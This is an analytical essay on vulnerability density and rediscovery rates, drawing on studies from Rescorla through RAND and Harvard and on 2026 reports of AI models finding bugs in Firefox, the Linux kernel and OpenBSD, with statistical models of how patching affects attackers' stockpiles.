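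Steven Bellovin (2004) defended Rescorla with a different argument. When one participant doubted that any program had infinitely many bugs, Bellovin quoted Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, which puts the chance that a repair introduces another defect at 20 to 50 per cent. A program could therefore begin with a limited number of bugs and still produce an endless series of them. If Brooks's figures held for vulnerabilities, 500 fixes would reduce the latent stock by only 250 to 400. Brooks was writing about defects of every kind, most of which don't affect security, so the share of fixes that introduce a new vulnerability is probably lower.

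### Six bugs or six thousand

Ten years later the same dispute came up in a debate about spying. The US National Security Agency (NSA) could either report the vulnerabilities it found or keep them for its own attacks. Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, argued that the right choice depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse, each fix improves security and may stop a foreign government from using a bug it already knows. If they are dense, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so reporting a bug gives almost no protection from the next attack.

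Schneier believed that the stock was dense, but he still wanted the NSA to report nearly every vulnerability it found. He argued that some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others, and that when one person finds a bug, another probably soon will or already has. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that put a large part of the web at risk. It went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Simon's waves of interest would produce this pattern.

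In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, his August 2014 keynote at the Black Hat security conference, Dan Geer of the CIA-backed investment firm In-Q-Tel argued that the value of fixing a vulnerability depends on how many there are. If a program has six, fixing one removes a sixth of the danger, but if it has 6,000, fixing one "has no detectable value" (Geer 2014). Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough to exhaust. He proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market at ten times any competing bid and publish them all, which would wipe out its adversaries' arsenals. But colleagues were seeing web applications with 20,000 variables that only a machine could have written, and he worried that he did not know how machine-made vulnerabilities would change his analysis.

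Both men were asking about software as a whole. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposed that the answer depends on the software. In that post's view, experts have studied OpenSSL and the Chrome browser so closely that vulnerabilities in them are sparse and each fix matters. But the world's software is so large, and grows so fast, that fixing bugs in a random internet-connected gadget makes no difference to the total. This would reconcile Holley's confidence about Firefox with Schneier's pessimism about software in general.

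Anthropic's Mythos results revived the question in 2026. HackerOne concluded that the stock of vulnerabilities had always been dense and that older methods were too weak to reveal it. It worried most that organisations used to fixing a few bugs at a time would fall behind now that models find them so quickly. It also noted that a dense stock favours attacks with several steps, such as moving from an employee's laptop to a server and then to a database. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw at each of five steps, the whole attack succeeds about once in 400 attempts. If the chance is 90 per cent, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time, so extra layers of defence help much less than their number suggests.

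HackerOne's evidence does not fully support its conclusion. The company relied partly on an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tried to exploit the same set of Firefox vulnerabilities. Opus produced two working exploits and Mythos produced 181. Because both models started from the same bugs, the difference measures their skill at exploiting bugs, not how many bugs Firefox contains. It does show that more of the known bugs are exploitable than people had thought, so more of the supply is useful to attackers.

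*Cybersecurity after Mythos* (June 2026), from the newsletter MTS, rejected an even stronger claim made online, that a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD implies an infinite supply and makes patching useless. It said the claim would be more persuasive if Mythos had found a thousand such bugs, and that one old flaw in OpenBSD and a few hundred in Firefox looked like a supply in which each bug is a little harder to find than the last. But Anthropic presented the OpenBSD flaw as an example, so it doesn't show how many such bugs Mythos found.

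Schneier has since moved closer to the optimists. In a blog post of 14 September, he noted that Microsoft had fixed a record 570 vulnerabilities in its July update, about 620 in August and about 972 in September (Schneier, 2026). He predicted that the numbers would keep rising as models improved, then fall as the models ran out of vulnerabilities to find. He did not guess how high the peak would be or when it would come.

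Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, thinks that no search could find some of the vulnerabilities, however good the model. A program's code never fully specifies what people want from it. A model reading the code of a hospital's records system may find that receptionists can open test results, but may be unable to tell from the code whether the hospital intended this. Modern systems also consist of parts run by different organisations that don't share their code with each other, so nobody can check the whole. Both points weaken Holley's expectation that defenders can find every flaw, though less so for a browser, whose makers can read nearly all of its code and know what it is for.

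If vulnerabilities are dense, fixing them one at a time is the wrong approach. Niels Provos argues in *The Day After the Zero-Days* (2026) that faster patching cannot keep up with AI-driven discovery and that developers should design software so that whole classes of bug don't matter. Schneier made a similar point in 2014 about tools that remove entire classes of bug at once, and Mozilla's frozen prototypes are a small example of this.

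None of these writers has a reliable count of the vulnerabilities. Gaynor, who works at Anthropic, writes in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that the number of vulnerabilities in a body of code is one of the hardest things for a security engineer to know. He adds that people tend to assume the rate of discovery will stay the same. A new kind of searcher can suddenly make that assumption wrong, and it would also have invalidated any total that Rescorla's method had produced from older finds.

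### How many fixes would disarm an attacker

Suppose that an attacker knows ten vulnerabilities in a program and that defenders find and fix 500, with every machine installing the fixes. Suppose also that the two sides search independently, so that each of the attacker's ten is as likely as any other vulnerability to be among the 500. If N vulnerabilities exist, the average number that the attacker keeps is

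10 × (1 − 500/N).

If 1,000 vulnerabilities exist, the attacker keeps five of the ten on average, so the defenders have cut the arsenal in half. If 100,000 exist, the attacker keeps an average of 9.95, so the same work barely reduces the arsenal. Geer draws the same contrast between six and 6,000, but for the latent stock rather than the attacker's arsenal.

Fixing half of an attacker's vulnerabilities may not stop an attack, because one that still works can be enough. If defenders have fixed a share *d* of the stock of vulnerabilities, the chance that they have fixed a particular one is *d*, and the chance that they have fixed all ten that an attacker holds is *d*¹⁰.

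| Share of the stock fixed | Fixes needed if 1,000 exist | Fixes needed if 100,000 exist | Attacker's ten that survive, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 75% | 750 | 75,000 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 90% | 900 | 90,000 | 1 | 35% |
| 93.3% | 933 | about 93,300 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99% | 990 | 99,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Defenders must fix about 93 per cent of all existing vulnerabilities to have an even chance of removing all ten of the attacker's, since 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. If developers fixed the 70 to 80 per cent that Chauvin estimated for Mythos Preview and earlier tools, that chance would be between 3 and 11 per cent.

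Larger arsenals are harder to empty. In 2014 Schneier inferred that the US government held a hundred or more zero-days, because Stuxnet, the sabotage program attributed to the United States and Israel, had used four at once. To have an even chance of removing all of an attacker's hundred zero-days, defenders need to fix 99.3 per cent of the stock. The task is easier when an attack needs more than one flaw, as attacks on browsers usually do. If an attacker holds ten flaws and needs any two of them, defenders have an even chance of leaving fewer than two once they have fixed about 84 per cent of the stock.

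All these figures assume independence, which Rescorla also assumed and Simon rejected. A reader's comment under Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) describes the two extremes. If attackers and defenders search in the same way, fixing bugs is worthwhile even with a dense stock, because the fixes remove exactly the bugs that attackers know. If attackers look mainly where defenders don't, fixing bugs may not help even with a sparse stock. In the example, if the 500 vulnerabilities that defenders find include nine of the attacker's ten because both sides favour the same parts of the code, the attacker is left with one, whether the program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities or 100,000.

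Independence also matters when estimating the stock of bugs. Geer borrowed a method that biologists use to count frogs. In HackerOne's illustration, they mark and release 41 frogs, then later catch 62 and find marks on six, so the pond holds about 41 × 62 ÷ 6, or 424 frogs. Similarly, if defenders know 500 bugs and an attacker knows ten, five of which the defenders also know, the estimated stock is 1,000. But if both sides favour the same easy bugs, they will share more than chance would produce, and the estimate will be too low. Even then, the overlap directly measures the share of the attacker's bugs that the defenders have found.

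## How often separate searchers find the same bug

A fix hurts only an attacker who has found that bug or would later find it, so both sides of the dispute need to know how often separate searchers find the same bugs. The overlap can be a different share of the defenders' finds than of the attacker's. Suppose that defenders find 300 bugs in a program, an attacker finds 200, and 30 bugs are on both lists. The defenders have found 15 per cent of the attacker's bugs, so fixing everything on their list would remove that share of them. The attacker has found 10 per cent of the defenders' bugs, so nine in ten of the fixes do this attacker no harm. Researchers have mostly measured the second kind of figure, because their records start from bugs reported to developers.

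### Measurements from before AI search

Rescorla argued against bug-hunting on the assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore. Ozment tested that assumption in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit several finders for one bug. He checked the finders' own reports, or wrote to them, to make sure they had worked separately. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited at least one outside finder for 182 vulnerabilities. For 14 of these, or 7.7 per cent, two or three people had found the bug independently.

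This method misses many collisions. It counts a second finder only if their report arrives before Microsoft releases a patch, because nobody has a reason to report a bug that is already fixed. Fixes usually took less than three months. The median for the 14 rediscovered bugs was about 110 days, which suggests that slower fixes left more time for a collision. Microsoft received three reports of one of these bugs within nine weeks. The second report of another came more than two years after the first.

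Several of the reasons Ozment gave for rediscovery fit the waves of interest that Simon had described on the cryptography list. A new kind of target can start such a wave. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in image-processing libraries. Ozment also listed the use of similar tools, which has since become the most important reason.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND studied an actual stockpile of 207 exploits that a private group, which they call BUSBY, had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities outsiders had since found and made public. To imitate an organisation that regularly discards exploits once their vulnerabilities are public, they calculated the share of the stockpile's vulnerabilities that became public in each year. The median was 5.76 per cent.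 With 90-day periods the median was 0.87 per cent, and over all 14 years about 40 per cent became public.

They also estimated how long exploits last, using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years from the day BUSBY found the vulnerability. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software reliably predicted how long an exploit would last, though the sample may have been too small to show a link.

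These two results are hard to reconcile. If the yearly risk were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that outsiders found about 13.5 per cent of the surviving bugs each year, more than twice the better-known figure. The results probably differ partly because they cover different bugs. The life estimate uses only 127 exploits, all of which were either still secret or known to have become public. The yearly figure also includes bugs that developers had removed by accident while rewriting code, and bugs whose status was unclear. It is also a median, so it gives no extra weight to years when outsiders found unusually many bugs, and the years varied a great deal. An attacker with a similar stockpile of 100 zero-days should therefore have expected to lose roughly six to 13 of them a year to other people's searches.

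*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, July 2017), a Harvard study and the largest of these, reported that 15 to 20 per cent of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities were found independently at least twice within a year. Herr and Schneier combined this rate with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the NSA held, and suggested that bugs the agency kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year.

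Three months later, in October, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) corrected the figures in *Taking Stock*. Their data on Google's Chrome browser had relied on a "duplicate" label in the public bug tracker, but many of those duplicates were repeat reports from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic fuzzing system, and others were several reports filed by one person. This time they counted a duplicate only if two different parties had reported the bug, and they checked the Chrome cases by hand. The overall rate fell to 12.7 per cent, or 340 of 2,679 vulnerabilities. They also dropped the calculation about the NSA, since nobody outside government knows what kinds of bug it keeps.

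| Study | Bugs | Number | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | 182 | 7.7% before the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private exploit stockpile, 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.76% in the median year |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% before the patch |
| | Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% before the patch |
| | Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% before the patch |
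| | OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% before the patch |

The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. Two parties found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project's records list only one finder, so Heartbleed does not count as a rediscovery in the table.

### Why the older figures differ

Herr and colleagues argued that RAND's rediscovery rate was too low, especially its figure of under 1 per cent in 90 days. In their own data, outsiders reported 9.5 per cent of Chrome's serious bugs and 20.2 per cent of Android's a second time within three months.

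Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. BUSBY's collection held only flaws that its staff thought worth turning into working attacks, and about 60 per cent of them were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. The Harvard team counted all the serious bugs that people had reported in a few open-source programs, including many that nobody could easily exploit. Easier and milder bugs seem more likely to be found by more than one person. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, told the Harvard team that 16.9 per cent of its most severe bugs were reported more than once, compared with 28.1 per cent of bugs one grade less severe.

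The two teams also compared different groups of searchers. The RAND team compared one private group with the rest of the world, and thought the overlap was small partly because private exploit developers look for different bugs and use different methods. The Harvard team compared people who reported bugs with one another. These people read the same blogs and compete for the same bounties, and when a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one component, others look there too. Their finds are therefore not fully independent, and neither are those of attackers who read the same blogs.

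RAND's measure is more relevant to defender-first release, because it starts from a stockpile like an attacker's and measures how much of it other people's searches removed. But the stockpile was small, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called it potentially idiosyncratic. It also came from a single group whose identity RAND keeps secret, so nobody else can check the data. There is almost no direct evidence about a government's stockpile. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, the leak included five serious vulnerabilities, one of which somebody else had already found and used. Herr and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from that 20 per cent rate, because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock had leaked.

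These figures are discouraging for a head start of six to twelve months. The studies suggest that fixing 1,000 randomly chosen bugs in 2017 would have removed between 60 and 220 that other people would have found within a year. The other fixes would still have lowered the latent stock, but any benefit against attackers would have come years later. These figures may no longer hold, because both sides can now run similar models over the same code.

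### Duplicates among people searching with AI

Willy Tarreau helps handle reports to the Linux kernel's private security list. In a comment that Willison (2026) republished on 3 April, he wrote that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. The list had also begun to receive duplicate reports every day, from pairs of people who had found the same bug with the same or slightly different tools.

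Later that month the same complaint came up on oss-security, a mailing list where open-source developers discuss vulnerabilities. Developers normally work on a serious flaw under embargo, meaning that everyone who knows of it keeps quiet until the fix is ready. Clemens Lang wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues before the embargoes had ended. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that the kernel's developers were seeing this too, with duplicates arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

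In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. He argued that a bug somebody finds with standard tools, without the resources of a nation state, is by definition not secret. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, thought this was "only 99.9% true" because he had used such tools to find bugs that nobody else had found, though he said this depended heavily on luck and on how a person worked with the model. But duplicates had risen sharply, with up to three reports of one issue within two days. He added that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

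Two days later he drafted a rule that is now in the Linux kernel's documentation. Anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public, because such bugs "surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters should say that they have a program that triggers the bug, but should not publish the program.

The rule amounts to a very high estimate of Rescorla's *p*, the chance that an attacker rediscovers a bug somebody else has just found. On his formula, reporting a bug lowers the expected damage if the private phase of an attack does more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much damage as the public phase. That threshold is almost seven times if *p* is 12.7 per cent, and about a thousandth if *p* is 99.9 per cent. Tarreau did not mean his figure literally, though, and he was talking about other researchers, who may look for different bugs than attackers do.

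None of these developers published a count, and some of the increase in duplicates would occur even if people searched the same way as before. If 20 times as many reports arrive each week, each bug has about 20 times as many chances of being reported again before the fix is ready. Searchers whose collision rate of 1 per cent produced about one duplicate a year at the old volume would produce several a week at the new one.

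Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest in May 2026, is a better stand-in for attackers, because contestants keep their bugs secret until they go on stage. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reported that submissions to the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, had risen 450 per cent in a year. Dustin Childs, who speaks for the Initiative, attributed the surge in contest entries to researchers using AI to find bugs and write them up. The contest ran out of room and for the first time turned away people who had working exploits. One of them, ggwhyp, had a complete attack on Firefox and reported it to Mozilla instead. Childs confirmed that Mozilla's fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries".

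Defender-first release is meant to have this effect. A defender received one report, and the fix also broke attacks that other people had never disclosed. Childs did not say how many entries the fix removed, or whether they used the same bug as ggwhyp's attack or only shared a step with it. Browser attacks usually chain several flaws, so fixing any one can break the whole attack.

The rest of the contest shows much less overlap. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that 16 of the 22 entries on the first day worked, and that three of those 16 relied on already known bugs. That is 19 per cent, within the range the Harvard team found in 2017. Two of the three attacked AI coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, whose makers already knew of the bugs. The first day also produced 24 previously unknown zero-days. The sample is small. The contestants were also among the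 best in the world, so ordinary users of the same AI tools may find the same bugs more often.

### Anthropic's duplicates

Anthropic's public ledger of the bugs it has found seems to offer a larger sample. Each entry is a hash, a string of characters computed from a bug's details, which hides the bug now but lets anyone check later that Anthropic knew of it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that entries marked as duplicates rose from two on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November (1,654 elsewhere in the article). Patrick Garrity, who wrote it, took this as proof that other people were finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic held on to them without disclosing them.

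In the ledger's glossary, Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. According to the notes on the November update, Anthropic found many such repeats among its reports, marked them, and stopped counting them in its totals. The jump therefore came from Anthropic correcting its own records and is not evidence that anyone else found the same bugs.

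The repeats make up about 23 per cent of the 7,349 entries on the ledger, so Anthropic's own searches often found the same bug more than once. A search that starts once from every source file, like Carlini's, could easily reach one flaw from several files. If one company's searches overlap this much, searches by two companies running similar models over the same project may well overlap too.

Anthropic withdraws some entries for bugs that outsiders already knew about and puts a separate verdict on the published cards for others. The ledger had 419 withdrawn entries in November, but this total cannot be read as a collision rate because it also includes findings that Anthropic retracted or edited.

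Patch dates are a better sign of how often this happens. In September, Garrity (2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) found 18 published bugs that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. At that time, the ledger marked 202 findings as fixed. If those include the 18, someone else had found about 9 per cent of them first, although developers may have removed some of these flaws by chance while changing the code. In an earlier article, VulnCheck described one definite collision, in which AISLE, another AI bug-finding team, found an OpenSSL vulnerability and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

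Nine per cent is close to the older rates for Chrome and far below what the kernel developers describe. One reason may be that few people search most of the projects on Anthropic's list, while many search the Linux kernel. If so, overlap depends at least as much on how many people search a project as on the tool they use.

### Estimating the stock from the overlap

Capture–recapture, the frog-counting method that Geer borrowed, estimates the total number of bugs from the overlap between two searches. In the example, defenders found 300 bugs and the attacker found 200, with 30 in common, so the attacker found a tenth of the defenders' bugs. If the attacker also found a tenth of all bugs, the total is about 2,000 (300 × 200 ÷ 30).

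Together the two sides have found 470 different bugs, so about 1,530 remain that neither has found. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. If the true total were 2,000, the number of bugs found by both sides would usually be between about 21 and 39, which would give estimates of the total from roughly 2,900 down to 1,500.

Shared tools cause a much larger error, and they always make the estimate too low. Suppose the program contains 2,000 bugs, but both sides use a model that can recognise only 500 of them. Two random samples of 300 and 200 from those 500 would have 120 bugs in common on average, and the formula would give a stock of 500. That is the correct count of the bugs this model can find, but it leaves out the other 1,500.

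In the table below, the true stock of bugs stays at 2,000 and only the way the two sides search changes. In each case the defenders fix all 300 bugs they find, and every machine installs the fixes.

| How the two sides search | Bugs in common | Estimated stock before the fixes | Attacker's 200 bugs that survive | True stock after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bug equally likely | 30 | 2,000 | 170 | 1,700 |
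| Both limited to the same 500 bugs | 120 | 500 | 80 | 1,700 |
| Attacker finds only what defenders find | 200 | 300 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Attacker avoids the code that defenders search | 5 | 12,000 | 195 | 1,700 |

The last column is the same in every case. In the third case, the defenders have fixed every vulnerability in the arsenal, and the formula gives a stock of 300, all of them fixed. Anyone who trusted that estimate would conclude that the program had no vulnerabilities left, when it still contained 1,700.

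The error does not require a sharp line between bugs that a model can and cannot find. It is enough that some bugs are easier than others for both sides. Let *p* be a bug's chance of turning up in the defenders' search and *q* its chance of turning up in the attacker's. The formula then gives, on average, about

true stock ÷ (1 + *c*),

where *c* is the covariance of *p* and *q* across all the bugs, divided by the product of their averages. Covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, *c* is zero and the estimate is right. If bugs that are easy for one side are easy for the other, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. In the second row of the table *c* is 3, so the formula finds only a quarter of the stock. Two searchers who avoid each other's ground make *c* negative, which inflates the estimate.

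Ablon and Bogart, writing about stockpiles, argued that a high collision rate doesn't necessarily mean the bugs were easy to find, though people often assume it does. Researchers who use the same techniques can often find the same bugs, even ones buried deep in the code.

The Harvard data suggest that bugs differed greatly in difficulty even before AI. Of Chrome's serious bugs, 10.8 per cent had at least one duplicate report, and about 20 per cent of those had two or more. If all the bugs had been equally easy to find, that second share should have been only about 6 per cent. For Android, the actual share was around 30 per cent and the expected share about 12 per cent. One vulnerability had 11 duplicates. Some people file the same bug under several names to collect extra bounties, which would exaggerate the pattern, and bugs that stayed unpatched for longer had more time to collect reports.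 Still, the gap between the actual and expected figures is wide enough to suggest that a minority of easy bugs produced a good share of the duplicates.

Tarreau's figures allow a similar test for AI searchers. This estimate counts a repeat report of a bug as a duplicate if it arrives within a week of the first. At five reports a day, each new report can match any of about 35 from the previous week, which makes 175 possible pairs a day. If reporters drew their bugs at random from a stock of N, they would produce 175/N duplicates a day, so one duplicate a day implies a stock of about 175 bugs. At ten reports a day, one duplicate a day implies a stock of about 700.

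Both numbers are too small. Shoshitaishvili's team found about 1,000 vulnerabilities in the kernel with older models, and it must have contained more. The people reporting to the kernel list must therefore have been searching mostly within the same small share of its vulnerabilities. A longer window would raise the estimate, but Kroah-Hartman described duplicates arriving within days, so a one-week window is already generous.

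If AI searchers keep finding the same few hundred kernel bugs, defenders who fix them remove most of what a newcomer with the same tools would find. This overlap doesn't show how many other vulnerabilities the kernel has, and those remain for anyone who searches differently.

### Attackers who do not search like everyone else

Nearly all the evidence of high overlap comes from people who reported their bugs or entered a contest. Bugs that attackers keep secret don't appear in bug trackers, and in the one large study of a private stockpile, outsiders found few of its bugs in any given year. Models may have increased the overlap for attackers who simply run a popular model over a popular program. An attacker with a skilled team has a strong reason to look elsewhere, since a bug that others are about to report will soon be useless. The Linux rule strengthens that incentive by making so many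 AI-found bugs public at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an attacker holds 200 vulnerabilities, 150 found with a model like the defenders' and 50 through its own methods. Defenders fix 80 per cent of the first group, because the tools overlap so heavily, and 6 per cent of the second, which is RAND's yearly rate. On average the attacker keeps 30 of the first group and 47 of the second. Its arsenal has shrunk by more than 60 per cent, but most of the remaining bugs are ones that the defenders' model tends to miss.

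Overlap also helps only the side that finds the bug first. If a defender and an attacker with equal tools find the same bug on the same day, the attacker can use it until the fix is installed. Early access avoids this if the head start is longer than the time needed to fix the bug and install the fix on people's machines. If attackers already know about the bug, or would find it with their own methods during the head start, the fix comes too late to prevent the first attacks, though it still ends them.

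## Whether repeated searches of the same code find fewer bugs

If finding and fixing bugs uses up the supply, people who keep searching the same code in the same way should find fewer bugs for the same effort. The code has to stay the same apart from the fixes, because new code brings new bugs. The search method has to stay the same too, because a better tool finds bugs that the old one missed. The number of bugs found also has to be divided by the effort spent, because more searchers find more bugs whether or not the supply is shrinking.

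### How a raw count misleads

A hypothetical program has 1,000 bugs, and nobody changes its code except to fix them. One unit of effort, such as a year of one researcher's work, finds 5 per cent of the remaining bugs, and the amount of effort doubles every year.

| Year | Units of effort | Bugs found and fixed | Found per unit | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| 2 | 2 | 93 | 46 | 857 |
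| 3 | 4 | 159 | 40 | 698 |
| 4 | 8 | 235 | 29 | 463 |

The number of bugs found each year nearly quintuples while the stock of bugs falls by more than half, so anyone who saw only the first number would conclude that the program was getting worse. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that the program is improving. If half the researchers lose interest, the number of bugs found drops by about half, although the stock has hardly changed.

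In 2005, Ozment re-examined Rescorla's argument that bug-hunting barely reduces the supply of vulnerabilities. The reliability models Rescorla used assume that the program changes only when bugs are repaired and that the time scale reflects the effort spent searching. Rescorla's data met neither condition well. Ozment also found that the database often dated a bug's introduction too late, because whoever reported the bug had tested only the newest version. This error makes bugs look shorter-lived than they are and so exaggerates depletion, yet Rescorla had still found very little depletion.

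### Old code in OpenBSD

To get better data, Ozment turned to OpenBSD, whose developers keep every past version of their source code in a public archive. He chose it because its developers search hard for bugs, which made it a favourable place to look for depletion. For each vulnerability that became public between December 1997 and May 2000, he looked up the day the developers fixed it and traced the faulty lines back to the day they were written. Of the 44 he started with, 39 were already in version 2.2, the release at the start of the period. Because these 39 were all found in the same old code, bugs in code added later can't hide a decline in discoveries.

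He then fitted ten standard models to the monthly counts, and two fitted acceptably. One estimated that version 2.2 started with about 50 vulnerabilities and had 11 left. It also estimated that every 100 fixes introduced 15 new faults, a lower rate than the 20 to 50 per cent that Brooks gave for defects in general. The other model's estimate of the original total was 43, with an upper limit of 57, and it estimated that four remained. By either estimate, people had found at least two thirds of the vulnerabilities within 30 months.

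Ozment did not claim that this settled the matter. Rescorla pointed out to him that models without depletion might have fitted the same 39 points. One of Ozment's two successful models also assumes that discoveries first rise and then fall because searchers need time to learn a program, which is an odd assumption for code that was mostly years old.

A year later he and Stuart Schechter extended the work to seven and a half years and 15 releases in *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006). Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62 per cent were "foundational", meaning that they were in the code when the study began. Reports of foundational vulnerabilities slowed from about one every 20 days to about one every 42. But the first half of them took more than two and a half years to be reported, and they estimated that about a third were still undiscovered at the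 end. Ozment added a note to his earlier paper saying that depletion had started later and gone more slowly than he had predicted.

The 2005 models put the total number of vulnerabilities in the old code at 57 or fewer. By the end of the second study, people had reported about 87 in nearly the same code, and the new estimate of the total was about 129. The first estimate was too low because it was based on a curve fitted to early finds, in which a pause in discoveries looked like the end of the supply. Even the second estimate covers only the kinds of flaw that people could find at the time. The OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic publicised in 2026 entered the code in about 1999 and was there for most of the study, but nobody reported it.

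Neither study could measure how much effort went into searching. If researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD, reports would have fallen without any depletion. If more people were looking each year, the true decline was steeper than the recorded one. Ozment suggested counting the different people who posted to the main security mailing lists as a rough substitute for effort. *Milk or Wine* is still the best evidence that human searching can deplete the stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities in a real program. It also gives an idea of the pace, as the discovery rate halved in seven and a half years.

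### What the next bug costs

Fuzzing makes search effort measurable because a fuzzer can count every input it tries. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), by software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme, builds on this by comparing a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a forest and wants to know how many species are still uncaught. Each input is a catch, and each bug or newly reached part of the program is a species.

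Ecologists already had estimators for this, and one of them goes back to Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking. If *n* inputs have triggered some bugs, and *f*₁ of those bugs have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next input triggers a new bug is about

*f*₁ ÷ *n*.

Bugs seen only once are a sign of others not yet seen at all. When every known bug has turned up dozens of times, the search is nearly finished. A companion formula estimates the total, using *f*₂ for the number of bugs seen exactly twice:

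total ≥ bugs found + *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂).

Suppose that 10 million inputs have triggered 50 different bugs, ten of them once and five of them twice. The chance that the next input finds a new bug is one in a million, so the fuzzer will need about another million inputs to find one. The total number of bugs is at least 60 (50 + 100 ÷ 10), so at least ten remain to be found.

This is a better measure of depletion than a count of reports because it comes from a single search whose effort is known exactly. But the formula treats the chances of finding bugs as fixed, while modern fuzzers change them during the search by keeping inputs that reach new code and altering them further. The figures also don't account for bugs that the fuzzer could never trigger. For example, automated tests ran FFmpeg's faulty line five million times, but never with the particular data that would have exposed the flaw.

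Böhme and Brandon Falk later measured how much more computing power it takes to find additional bugs. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020) draws on more than four years of processor time spent on nearly 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in the same time could require doubling the number of machines again.

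The reason is that bugs differ in how easily an input triggers them. If bug *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of being triggered by any one input, the number of different bugs found after *n* inputs is on average

the sum over all bugs of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ.

A bug adds much to this sum only once *n* is about as large as 1 ÷ *p*ᵢ. Suppose that the easiest bug turns up once in 2,000 inputs, the next once in 4,000, and each later bug is half as likely as the one before. A million inputs then find about ten bugs, and two million find about 11. Finding about 20 takes a billion inputs, so a thousandfold increase in computing only doubles the number of bugs found.

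Rescorla's model assumes that all bugs are equally likely to be found, so a slow rate of discovery means either that few people are looking or that few bugs are left. If some bugs are much harder to find than others, discovery can slow almost to a stop while hundreds of the hardest remain. A defender still benefits if the attacker uses the same fuzzer on fewer machines, because the attacker will mostly rediscover bugs the defender has already fixed. An attacker with a different tool may do better, because that tool may easily find bugs the defender's fuzzer is unlikely to find.

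### Firefox before and after April

Firefox is the best place to check in 2026 whether repeated searches find fewer bugs, because fuzzers, outside researchers and several generations of AI models have all searched it, and Mozilla publishes what it fixes. Willison gives the figures behind Mozilla's chart of security bug fixes. Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in 2025, an average of 21.5 a month, and the monthly count stayed between 17 and 31. In 2026 it fixed 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

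The rise began with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team used it to search Firefox for two weeks. They started with the JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs programs sent by websites, and the model reported its first memory bug within 20 minutes. While they were checking that bug, it produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. The team scanned nearly 6,000 source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 became recognised vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February. In its public advisory on the flaws fixed in that release, Mozilla credits Anthropic's team with 22 of the 48 bugs it lists individually.

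Mozilla's engineers then built their own search system on top of their fuzzing infrastructure. It ran many copies of a model in parallel, each assigned to one file. They started with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when they got access. That search found the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

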